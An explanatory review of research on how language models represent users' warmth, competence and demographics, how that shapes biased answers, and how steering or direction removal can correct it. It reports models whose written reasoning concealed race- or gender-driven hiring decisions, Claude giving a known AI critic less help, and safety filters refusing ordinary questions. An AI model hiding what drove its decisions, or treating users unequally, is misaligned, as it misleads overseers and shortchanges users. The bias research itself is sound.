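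Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether the models respond negatively to any non-standard writing. Texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts with random errors produced too little of the same effect to explain the results. This makes it less likely that casual spelling alone caused the low competence readings that Deas and McKeown found for African American Language, although the two studies used different models and measures.

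These models are old, but later work finds similar effects. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models answered yes-or-no questions about people's traits and prospects, based on texts that differed only in dialect or only in a name. The table shows the average difference in the share of "yes" answers, in percentage points.

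| Question | African American Language minus standard English | Black names minus white names | Arab names minus white names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hireable | −30.5 | +3.1 | +7.6 |
| Self-disciplined | −14.8 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Warm | Not reported | −2.3 | −2.4 |

When the models were given names, they rated Black and Arab people as slightly less warm and less self-disciplined than white people, but more hireable. Hireability fell along with the ratings when the cue was dialect instead. Törnberg suspects that developers trained the models not to discriminate by name in hiring, which is easy to check for, and overcorrected. If so, warmth and competence ratings would predict how a model treats people only where developers have not trained it to treat them differently from how it rates them.

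A model that is biased against a group does not always rate it lower on every favourable trait. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that most biases against dialect speakers were moderate to large, but in a word-association task the result for "friendly" went against the expected stereotype. An audit that averaged friendliness with the other traits would hide this.

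### Names, statements and earlier conversations

The contrast between names and dialect suggests that a group does not have one fixed effect on a model. Weeber and colleagues tested this with 1,666 questions on matters such as salaries, medical symptoms and personal disputes. They compared groups by age, gender and race on each of eight tasks, so each cue had 24 chances to produce a significant difference between groups.

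| How the model learned about the user | Significant differences, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Name in the system prompt | 1 |
| Earlier conversation with a real person | 9 |
| Outright statement in the user's message | 20 |

The cues sometimes had opposite effects. On personal disputes and in political writing, scores were frequently higher for Black users than for white users when the cue was earlier conversations, but outright statements reversed the order. A single rating of Black people's warmth and competence can't predict both results, because it is the same whichever cue the model sees. A reading taken from each conversation could in principle differ between the cues, so readings of individual users are a more promising basis for prediction than ratings of groups.

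The conversations also differed in content, which Weeber and colleagues did not control. Such differences can matter a lot. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* found that answers to different groups were more alike when they used the same kind of cue than answers to a single group were when it used different kinds.

OpenAI's audit of ChatGPT, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, relied on names, the cue with the least effect in Weeber and colleagues' study. The researchers replayed the first messages of stored chats with different names for the user, as if ChatGPT had remembered the name from an earlier conversation. The audit covered six models and 66 tasks, with names associated with two genders and four races. A language model checked the answers for harmful stereotypes, and human raters largely agreed with its judgements.

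OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* reported that users' names made no difference to the overall quality of answers, and that fewer than 1% of the differences names did cause reflected a harmful stereotype. This is good evidence about names, but much weaker evidence about users whose dialect or earlier messages reveal more about them. OpenAI also did not measure how the models represented users' warmth or competence.

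### Recognised individuals

A model may also have information that identifies the user. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation Transluce, gave Claude the names, email addresses and occupations of 280 people, including well-known AI researchers, other celebrities and ordinary Americans. The tasks were unrelated to the user's identity. Claude predicted its own behaviour in dilemmas, estimated its chances of solving hard problems, graded answers and responded to requests that might be harmful.

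The last task comes close to testing the forecast of suspicion. Claude was 7.3 percentage points less likely to show suspicion toward Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, than toward ordinary users, and 8.1 points more likely to give her substantial help. It was 14 points more likely to show suspicion toward Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticising language models, than toward ordinary users, and 13 points less likely to give her substantial help.

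Both people are prominent experts, so a difference in competence probably doesn't explain the result. A difference in warmth could, if Claude treated a critic of AI as less well-intentioned. But Zhong and colleagues didn't measure warmth or competence, and Claude may have drawn on specific facts about each person. The people with the largest effects also varied between models. In GLM-5.2, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky caused the largest overall shift and Askell ranked 45th.

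Most people's names are not in a model's memory, and the average effects were small even for famous AI researchers. Claude's confidence that it would act as it had predicted was only 1.4 points lower for them. The same mechanism might still affect ordinary users as assistants store more facts about them, since a model that remembers a user's past requests would have less need to rely on a general impression.

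### A test of added predictive value

None of these studies shows whether warmth and competence improve predictions of treatment. A suitable test would start with many requests from different users, a score for each answer, and readings of each user's warmth and competence from the activations. Researchers would then compare three predictions of the answer scores:

1. from the request and the user's demographics alone;
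2. from these and overall favourability, the sum of the warmth and competence readings;
3. from all of these and the difference between the two readings.

If the second prediction is more accurate than the first, impressions add predictive information beyond demographics. If the third is more accurate than the second, distinguishing warmth from competence improves the prediction. Gallo and colleagues did not find this improvement for names in human hiring.

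The predictions have to be compared on groups that weren't used to fit them. Suppose researchers leave out older Hispanic women. The first prediction can still draw on data about other older people, other Hispanic people and other women. If the readings reduce the average squared error for the missing group from 0.20 to 0.15, they remove a quarter of it.

Testing on familiar groups can understate or overstate how useful the warmth and competence readings are. If the first prediction has a separate term for every group, that term already captures the group's average treatment, so the group's average warmth and competence can't add anything. If the first prediction has too few demographic terms, the readings may look useful only because they reveal a user's gender or race.

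Researchers may also want to know how much of a difference between two groups the impressions account for. In an invented example, answers to one group average 7.8 on a nine-point scale and answers to another average 7.3, a difference of 0.5. The competence readings average 0.7 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. Within each group, answer quality rises by 1.5 points as the reading goes from 0 to 1. The gap in readings therefore accounts for

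(0.7 − 0.5) × 1.5 = 0.3 points

or 60% of the difference, and leaves 0.2 points unexplained.

This 60% does not establish causation, because vaguer requests from the second group could lower both the competence readings and the quality of the answers. The calculation would then give 60% even if the model never used its impression of the user, in which case correcting that impression would not improve the answers. The regressions by Deas and McKeown have the same problem. The share could also be too low, because a probe that measures the impression badly will miss some of its effect.

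Experiments on hiring avoid part of this problem. *The “Big Two” in Hiring Discrimination* describes an experiment that randomly added statements about a warm personality or strong skills to job applications, so any consistent difference in employers' responses must come from the statements. Researchers could do the same with messages to a chatbot. But a statement about the user's skills also gives the model useful information, so a better answer would not prove that an impression of competence caused it.

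Researchers can study the link between impressions and treatment more directly in models than in employers. *Inferring incompetence from employment status* proposes that unemployed applicants get fewer callbacks because employers see them as less competent, but notes that sending out applications can't test this because it doesn't reveal employers' perceptions. In an open-weight model, researchers can measure the model's impression of a person and score its answer to the same message. They can also change the impression without changing the message, which no one can do with an employer.

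### What two scores would miss

Even if warmth and competence passed this test, some unequal treatment would come from a specific stereotype rather than from these two dimensions. The jobs that the models Hofmann and colleagues tested linked most strongly with African American Language included singer, musician and comedian. A low competence score might predict that a model would choose less prestigious jobs, but not that it would choose musician over other jobs of similar prestige. GPT-5's career advice, which changed with a user's sport, may be another example.

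Törnberg's results for Hispanic names are even harder to explain with warmth and competence scores. Compared with white names, Hispanic names made models 3.6 points more likely to call a person intelligent, but also 2.2 points more likely to call the person poor and 2.7 points less likely to assume a background in science or engineering. A higher competence score would predict less assumed poverty and more assumed scientific or engineering experience.

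Religion can also matter separately from warmth and competence. Wang and colleagues found that models gave more unlawful help to users described as non-religious in both the Chinese and the American tests. Warmth might explain this, but a model could also associate religious belief directly with obeying rules. Similarly, if a user mentions an anxiety disorder and then reports chest pain, a model might blame the pain on anxiety and fail to recommend urgent care, even if it judges the user to be warm and competent.

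Other differences reflect real needs. Weeber and colleagues point out that extreme tiredness and nausea may not signal an emergency in most men but can be symptoms of a heart attack in women. A model that urged only women with these symptoms to seek care would be treating users differently for a good reason. An audit that counted every difference as bias would penalise the better answer, and warmth and competence scores would not help an auditor distinguish bias from a justified difference. One of Weeber and colleagues' datasets avoids this problem because doctors had checked that the right answer to each medical question was the same for everyone.

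Safety filters create differences in treatment that may have nothing to do with who the user is. In Törnberg's experiment with names, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave usable answers to only about 70% of the questions, because filters blocked many about negative traits. If people in one group ask more often about subjects that trigger a filter, such as drugs or weapons, they will get more refusals even from a model that has no information about who they are. In the data, these refusals would look like curt treatment of a disliked group.

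Researchers can separate the two explanations by sending the same request from different users, because a filter that responds only to the topic will refuse every user equally often. Zhong and colleagues did this with borderline requests. The average rate of outright refusal was similar for famous AI researchers and ordinary users, but suspicion and the amount of help varied from person to person, so an audit that counted only refusals would have missed most of those differences.

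## Changing representations to correct stereotyped treatment

Suppose an audit finds that a chatbot gives women simpler answers than men to the same questions about investing. A stereotype could produce this difference in three steps: the model infers from a message that the writer is a woman, represents her as less competent, and simplifies its answer accordingly. Developers can try to correct any of these steps.

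| What they correct | Change in this example | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|
| The inferred group | The model no longer distinguishes women from men | The difference depends on the model's representation of gender |
| The impression | The model reads women and men as equally competent | The difference depends on warmth or competence |
| The link from impression to answer | The model keeps its impression but no longer simplifies the answer because of it | Developers can tell unjustified uses of the impression from helpful ones |

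A model's impressions of people would be easiest to correct if its dimensions closely matched the human ones. If all of its stereotypes acted through warmth and competence, developers could correct those two dimensions and cover every group, including groups that nobody had tested. If only some stereotypes did, the same two corrections would miss others, such as the one that links a user's sport to suitable careers. If none did, developers would have to correct each group attribute separately.

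The more the direction for an inferred group overlaps with the directions for warmth and competence, the more a correction to the group, such as a change of gender, also changes the model's impression of a person's ability. Other corrections target the link between the model's representation of a person and its answer. If the model represents people by warmth and competence, that would suggest where to look for this link, because the BIAS map predicts a different kind of treatment from each dimension.

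### How steering one property moves others

In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Austin Kozlowski and Andrei Boutyline measured the effects of such overlap in two Llama models, with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. They used 360 words, such as "army" and "city", and 32 scales, such as soft–hard. They computed a direction for each scale from ten pairs of opposites, as in their earlier study of embeddings. The words' positions along these directions correlated with human ratings at between 0.3 and just over 0.8, depending on the scale.

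Many of the directions overlapped. If all 32 had been at right angles, any three components would have accounted for about 9% of their variation. The first three components accounted for over 45% in the small model and over 33% in the large one. Scales that correlated in the human ratings, such as two that both separate good from bad, also tended to have similar directions in the models.

To test whether the overlap affects a model's answers, Kozlowski and Boutyline asked the model questions such as whether it associates "piano" more with "soft" or "hard". They then steered the word along a different scale, such as beautiful–ugly, and measured how much the probability of each answer changed. They changed the activations only at the word "piano", so that steering could not directly make "soft" a more likely next word. Each vector they added was a third as long as the activation.

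The closer the directions of two scales were, the more steering along one changed the answers about the other. When the cosine similarity was negative, the answers moved the opposite way. This spillover was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, but so was the effect on the intended scale. The large model was roughly ten times harder to steer. Kozlowski and Boutyline therefore attribute the smaller spillover to the model's resistance to steering, not to greater independence between its features. A developer who steered it more strongly would presumably see the spillover return.

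The experiment changed how models rate words, many of which have nothing to do with people. Spillover seems to affect user representations too, since Holmov and colleagues found that steering one user attribute often flipped the model's answers about other attributes.

As with politeness in the toy model, the overlap between two directions determines the spillover within the activations. If competence and wealth have a cosine similarity of 0.4, a push of 3 along competence moves wealth by

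3 × 0.4 = 1.2

A developer who wanted the model to take a user's technical questions more seriously might find that it also recommended more expensive laptops.

Developers can avoid changing wealth by subtracting the part of the competence direction that it shares with the wealth direction before steering. The remaining direction has a length of √(1 − 0.4²) ≈ 0.92. After they rescale it to length 1, a push of 3 moves competence by about 2.75, only slightly less than 3, and does not move wealth.

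The loss is much larger for closely related properties. If the cosine similarity were 0.9, the remaining part would have a length of only 0.44, and the same push would move competence by 1.3. Moving it by 3 would take a push of almost 7, entirely along whatever distinguishes competence from wealth in the model. Such a push could produce activations unlike any the model normally computes and so distort its answers. This could be a problem in practice if models, like people, infer competence from status.

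### What survives when a direction is removed

Steering everyone by the same amount cannot close a gap between groups. If a model represents men as 5 for competence and women as 4, adding 2 to both gives 7 and 6. Similarly, when Wu and colleagues steered warmth upwards, the reviews of professors became warmer but stayed about as unequal as before. To close a gap, developers have to give everyone the same value, for example by removing each activation's component along the gender direction.

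This removes gender as a linear direction but leaves most of competence in place. Suppose the two have a cosine similarity of 0.3. The part of competence that lies along gender has a squared length of 0.3² = 0.09, so removing gender leaves

1 − 0.09 = 0.91

or 91% of competence's squared length. A competence penalty can therefore survive. Suppose women's messages average 2 units lower than men's along the gender direction, which points from female to male, and 1 unit lower along the part of competence at right angles to it. The gap in competence is

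0.3 × 2 + √0.91 × 1 ≈ 1.55

Removing gender eliminates the 0.6 that comes from the first term. The remaining 0.95 is 61% of the original penalty.

The result depends on how researchers find the gender direction. If they use the difference between the average activations for men's and women's messages, that direction includes the average gap in competence. Removing it makes the two averages equal on every property at that layer, but this holds only for messages like those the researchers used. A direction learned from names may not match the change in activations when a user mentions a job or a hobby, and the part that doesn't match remains.

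Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found a related problem in word embeddings. According to *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025), they found that removing a bias direction left the clusters of biased concepts intact. For instance, "nurse" and "receptionist" might no longer be closer to "she" than to "he" but still be close to each other and far from "engineer". A later computation could still use that grouping. A measure of bias based only on the removed direction would indicate success, because it would measure only what the correction was certain to change.

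### Correcting the inferred group

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested whether models represent users according to their stated identities. They built 14,000 conversations from templates. In some, a simulated user stated an identity and then asked for advice on six topics associated with a different group. For example, a man might ask about clothing design. They then used probes to infer the user's apparent group from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

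The stereotypes often outweighed what users had said about themselves. The probe read the wrong gender from Llama's activations in up to 38.6% of conversations. The effect was stronger in Gemma, whose activations matched the stereotyped gender more often than the stated one when users had said they were non-binary. The answers changed less than the activations. When users asked directly for their gender or race, the models hardly ever named the stereotyped group. But when users asked for something that depended on their gender, such as a story about themselves, Gemma mentioned the stereotyped gender in 8 to 26% more of its answers.

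Neplenbroek and colleagues corrected this by adding a multiple of the probe's weights for the stated group to the activations. Afterwards, the model ranked the stated group as most likely in more than 77% of conversations, and for many groups it did so in every conversation. When the multiple was too large, the model's answers consisted only of the group's name.

This corrects a mistake about who the user is, but it doesn't correct stereotyped treatment. A model that correctly represents a user as a woman may still give her simpler investment advice, and strengthening that representation could make the advice worse. Correcting the mistake would help a man whom the model had taken for a woman, but only because he would then get the better treatment the model gives men.

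Most users never state their gender or race, so the more useful correction would stop the model from inferring them. The researchers tried to do this by steering towards a "no information" class, but mostly failed. The models' answers to indirect questions generally mentioned the stereotyped group even more often, possibly because the probe learned "no information" from short introductions such as "Hello, I want to ask you some questions". Its direction may therefore represent a greeting without a self-description rather than uncertainty about the user.

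Removing group information worked better in hiring. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models decide which job applicants to interview, using CVs that differed only in signs of race or gender. They found each attribute's direction from the difference between two groups' average activations, rescaled so that unusually variable numbers would not dominate. They then moved every activation to the midpoint between the groups:

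new activation = old activation − (position − midpoint) × direction

If activations for men average 4 along the gender direction and those for women average 2, the correction sets every activation to 3 along that direction. The simpler method of removing the direction would set them all to 0, a value that may never normally occur in the model. In early trials, removing the direction severely damaged the Gemma 3 models but not two other models.

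Gaps in interview rates had reached 11 percentage points in the four open-weight models. The correction reduced them to less than 2.5 points in every test and usually to less than 1. The average acceptance rate in unbiased settings changed by at most 1.8 points. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B.

The correction also worked for a cue that the researchers had not used to find the directions. They added membership of an alumni network to otherwise anonymous CVs, naming either a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly white one, such as Emory. The models favoured applicants from the Black colleges, and correcting with the race direction, which came from separate invented scenarios, reduced that gap. Colleges differ in more than race, but this result suggests that race explained much of the gap.

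In every case where Karvonen and Marks found a bias, it favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. Correcting a model's impressions of applicants could make such a bias worse. Törnberg found that models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined but more hireable. If a hiring model had both tendencies, raising its impression of Black applicants to match that of white ones could widen the gap in interviews. Neutralising race would avoid this because it does not require knowing which group the bias favours.

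The applicants were described in a document rather than talking to the model. Yan and colleagues came closer to ordinary chatbot use with their matched conversations about films. They copied activations between the cued and neutral versions to find the layers where a cultural or demographic cue affected the recommendations. For each kind of cue, they then averaged the change it caused in the activations and removed that direction while three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters wrote recommendations.

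In conversations with cues to both race and age, subtracting the race direction from Qwen 3 8B's representations at a strength of 5 lowered the share of films associated with the user's race by 12.8 percentage points, or about two thirds of a film in a list of five. Subtracting a random direction changed almost nothing. A strength of 1 would remove the race component exactly. At 5, the component points the opposite way and is four times as large as before, so the intervention is closer to steering against the race cue than to removing it.

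The correction significantly reduced the targeted content in seven of 18 combinations of model and target. It left the other attribute's content unchanged in only three of those seven. The best case was Mistral, where removing gender cut gender-associated films by 16.9 points and hardly affected race-associated ones. In another test on Mistral, removing age cut age-associated films by 2.4 points but raised gender-associated films by 2.7. These figures may somewhat overstate how well the correction works, because the researchers reported each combination at whichever strength reduced the targeted content most.

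They also warn that the correction may hide information about the user's group without removing it. They counted films but did not test whether a new probe could still detect the group from the corrected activations. If it could, the model might still use that information in conversations about other topics.

### Correcting the impression

Researchers proposed correcting warmth and competence directly before they studied how chatbots represent users. Earlier methods of correcting bias needed a list of word pairs for each kind of bias, such as "man" and "woman" for gender, so they could not easily cover groups that researchers had neglected. The stereotype content model seemed to avoid this problem because its two dimensions, warmth and competence, apply to every group.

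*Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model*, a 2022 paper by Omrani and colleagues, tested the idea on word embeddings. They ranked professions by how close each was to words for one group, such as men, and again by how close it was to words for another, such as women. A correlation of 1 between the rankings would mean that neither group was specially associated with any profession.

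| Correction | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Remove warmth and competence fully | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Remove warmth and competence partially | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Remove the group's own direction partially | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The last two rows suggest that warmth and competence can replace separate corrections for gender, race and age. Deleting those two dimensions completely, however, barely helped, which is odd if they carried most of the bias. Unlike complete deletion, the partial method also adds one average vector to every word. This makes all the words more alike, which could bring the two rankings closer together whichever dimensions the researchers chose. Repeating the test with two unrelated dimensions, such as hot–cold and fast–slow, would show how much of the improvement depends on warmth and competence.

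The correction also lowered the embeddings' score on a standard test of analogies, from 0.39 to 0.29. Correcting gender, race and age separately lowered it further, to 0.25.

Ungless, Rafferty and colleagues (2022), in *A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model*, applied the idea to BERT, an early language model from Google. They trained it further to make its representations of Black, white and Mexican American names perpendicular to those of words for warmth and competence, while changing its other representations as little as possible. The table shows how strongly BERT associated favourable words with the white names, where 0 means no difference and 0.5 to 0.8 is a medium effect.

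| Words tested | Black and white names: before | After | Mexican American women and white men: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm or cold | 0.77 | −0.12 | 0.43 | −0.03 |
| Competent or incompetent | 0.67 | −0.18 | 0.51 | −0.04 |
| Pleasant or unpleasant | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Stereotypes of Mexican American women or white men | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

The first two rows are the least informative, because the training directly targeted warmth and competence. The last row is better evidence because it includes stereotypes that the researchers had not targeted, such as "feisty", and these associations also became much weaker. The test used different names from the training, so the correction was not limited to names the model had memorised. Scores on five language tasks stayed about the same or improved.

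The method saved researchers from having to list each group's stereotypes, but it still needed names from each group, so it did not fully cover groups that nobody had listed. Ungless and colleagues also assumed that a model would represent every marginalised group as both cold and incompetent. The stereotype content model predicts mixed stereotypes for many groups, and raising warmth for a group already seen as warm but incompetent could strengthen a patronising stereotype. Making the names perpendicular to both dimensions avoids this, but it hides any difference in how the model originally stereotyped the groups.

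Omrani, Salkhordeh Ziabari and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to large language models in *Social-Group-Agnostic Bias Mitigation via the Stereotype Content Model*. They reported results comparable to those of group-specific corrections on several bias benchmarks. In *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings*, Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) returned to word embeddings and extended the approach to combined identities, such as a race together with a gender. They found that it mostly preserved the relations between words.

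All of this work concerns associations with words, names and groups. A chatbot's impression of its user is harder to correct because part of that impression is useful. Both users in the laptop example say they know little about computers. A correction that set the model's estimate of every user's competence to the same middle value might make the model skip basic steps that both of them need, and explain those steps at length to an engineer.

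A more selective correction would remove only the part of the impression that comes from irrelevant cues. Researchers could take pairs of messages that differ only in spelling or dialect, average the difference in activations across the pairs, and remove that direction. The model would keep what the user says about their own knowledge. The paired texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English that Deas and McKeown used would be a good starting point. If the direction for careless spelling overlapped heavily with the one for real inexperience, the correction would still remove some useful information, but developers could measure that loss before using the correction.

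Group information can be useful too. Yan and colleagues point out that removing a model's representation of age might stop it from recommending suitable films to a child. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) uses three schools of moral philosophy to work out when tailoring an answer to a user's inferred background is appropriate. Measuring activations can't settle that question, so developers have to decide which differences in treatment they want before they remove any direction.

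### Correcting the link to the answer

The easiest way to stop a model from acting on what it infers about people is to tell it not to. This doesn't change the model's representations, so it can still adapt to people when that is useful, but it is unreliable. Karvonen and Marks included one of four instructions against discrimination in every hiring prompt. The instructions almost eliminated bias when the prompt contained little else. After the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, Mistral's gap between Black and white applicants rose from 2 to 11 points.

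The models' explanations did not reveal their bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Other tests of instructions had similarly uneven results. Yan and colleagues found that telling Mistral to ignore demographics sometimes made its recommendations more stereotyped. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that asking Llama 3 8B to reconsider its answers reduced the bias it passed on for nationality and physical appearance, left it unchanged for age and religion, and increased it for sexual orientation.

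Developers could instead limit a correction to tasks where an attribute should never matter. If they neutralised gender only while a model screens CVs, the model could still use gender when a woman describes symptoms that could signal a heart attack. Developers would need a reliable way to recognise the task, which may change within a conversation, such as when a user asks for help with a job application and then mentions chest pain.

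A more selective correction would let the model's representation of a user's competence affect how much an answer explains but not how accurate or thorough it is. Researchers could test whether these effects are separable by holding a request fixed, steering only that representation, and scoring the answers for difficulty, errors and omissions. If the harmful effects depended on different layers or attention heads from the useful one, developers could block them. If all the effects depended on the same components, developers would have to choose between adapting to users and treating them equally.

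### What a correction has to show

A correction should reduce disparities in conversations that real people write. Most of the tests described here used templates or invented dialogues, in which the cues are unusually strong. Neplenbroek and colleagues later studied real conversations by adding questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics to the end of them. Among the statistically significant differences, recommended salaries for the most distinct groups differed by an average of $342. Salaries recommended in individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000.

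Gaps that small are hard to measure. In Gemma's results, the recommendations for two users who had discussed different topics differed by about $1,680 on average. If the recommendations follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about $1,490. With that much variation, researchers would need roughly 300 conversations per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of $342, and about 1,200 to detect a gap half that size. A test with 50 conversations could easily miss the gap even if the correction had done nothing.

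The topic of a conversation predicted the models' advice better than the user's demographics did. Talking about a job search lowered the salary the models recommended, and younger people talked about job searches more often. Removing a representation of age would not fix this disparity if the models were responding only to the topic. Instructing the models not to base advice on the user's characteristics helped only with political questions.

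A correction should also not create new disparities in other attributes, which researchers can only check by testing attributes they did not target. Chand and colleagues ran 160 corrections on ten models, each aimed at bias about gender, race, religion or professions, and retested all four after each one. Their benchmark gives a model a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and compares the probabilities of a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated continuation. The combined score improved significantly for the targeted bias in only 20.6% of cases and worsened significantly in 31.5% of the tests on other biases.

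Part of that damage may be a loss of coherence rather than an increase in bias, because the score combines the two:

score = coherence × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

Here S is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotype, so 50 is ideal. Suppose a model starts with a coherence of 90 and an S of 60, which gives a combined score of 72. A correction that improves S to 55 but lowers coherence to 80 also gives 72. Because the combined score doesn't show either change, researchers should report S and coherence separately. The results for religion are noisy because the benchmark has only 78 items about it.

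*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) used a similar design with more attributes. It trained three models against gender bias and compared bias across nine sensitive attributes before and after training. A test of a correction based on warmth and competence should include biases that the two dimensions are least likely to capture, such as assumptions about health or suitable careers. It should also include combinations of attributes, because a correction that works for women and for Black users on average may not work for Black women.

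Finally, a correction should not make the answers worse. Lowering the quality of the favoured group's answers would close a gap without helping anyone, so researchers have to report quality for each group as well as the difference between groups. A general knowledge test is not enough, because a model could keep all its knowledge and still lose the ability to explain something to a beginner. In a better test, beginners and experts from each group would use the corrected and uncorrected models for the same task, without knowing which was which, and researchers would compare how often they completed it.
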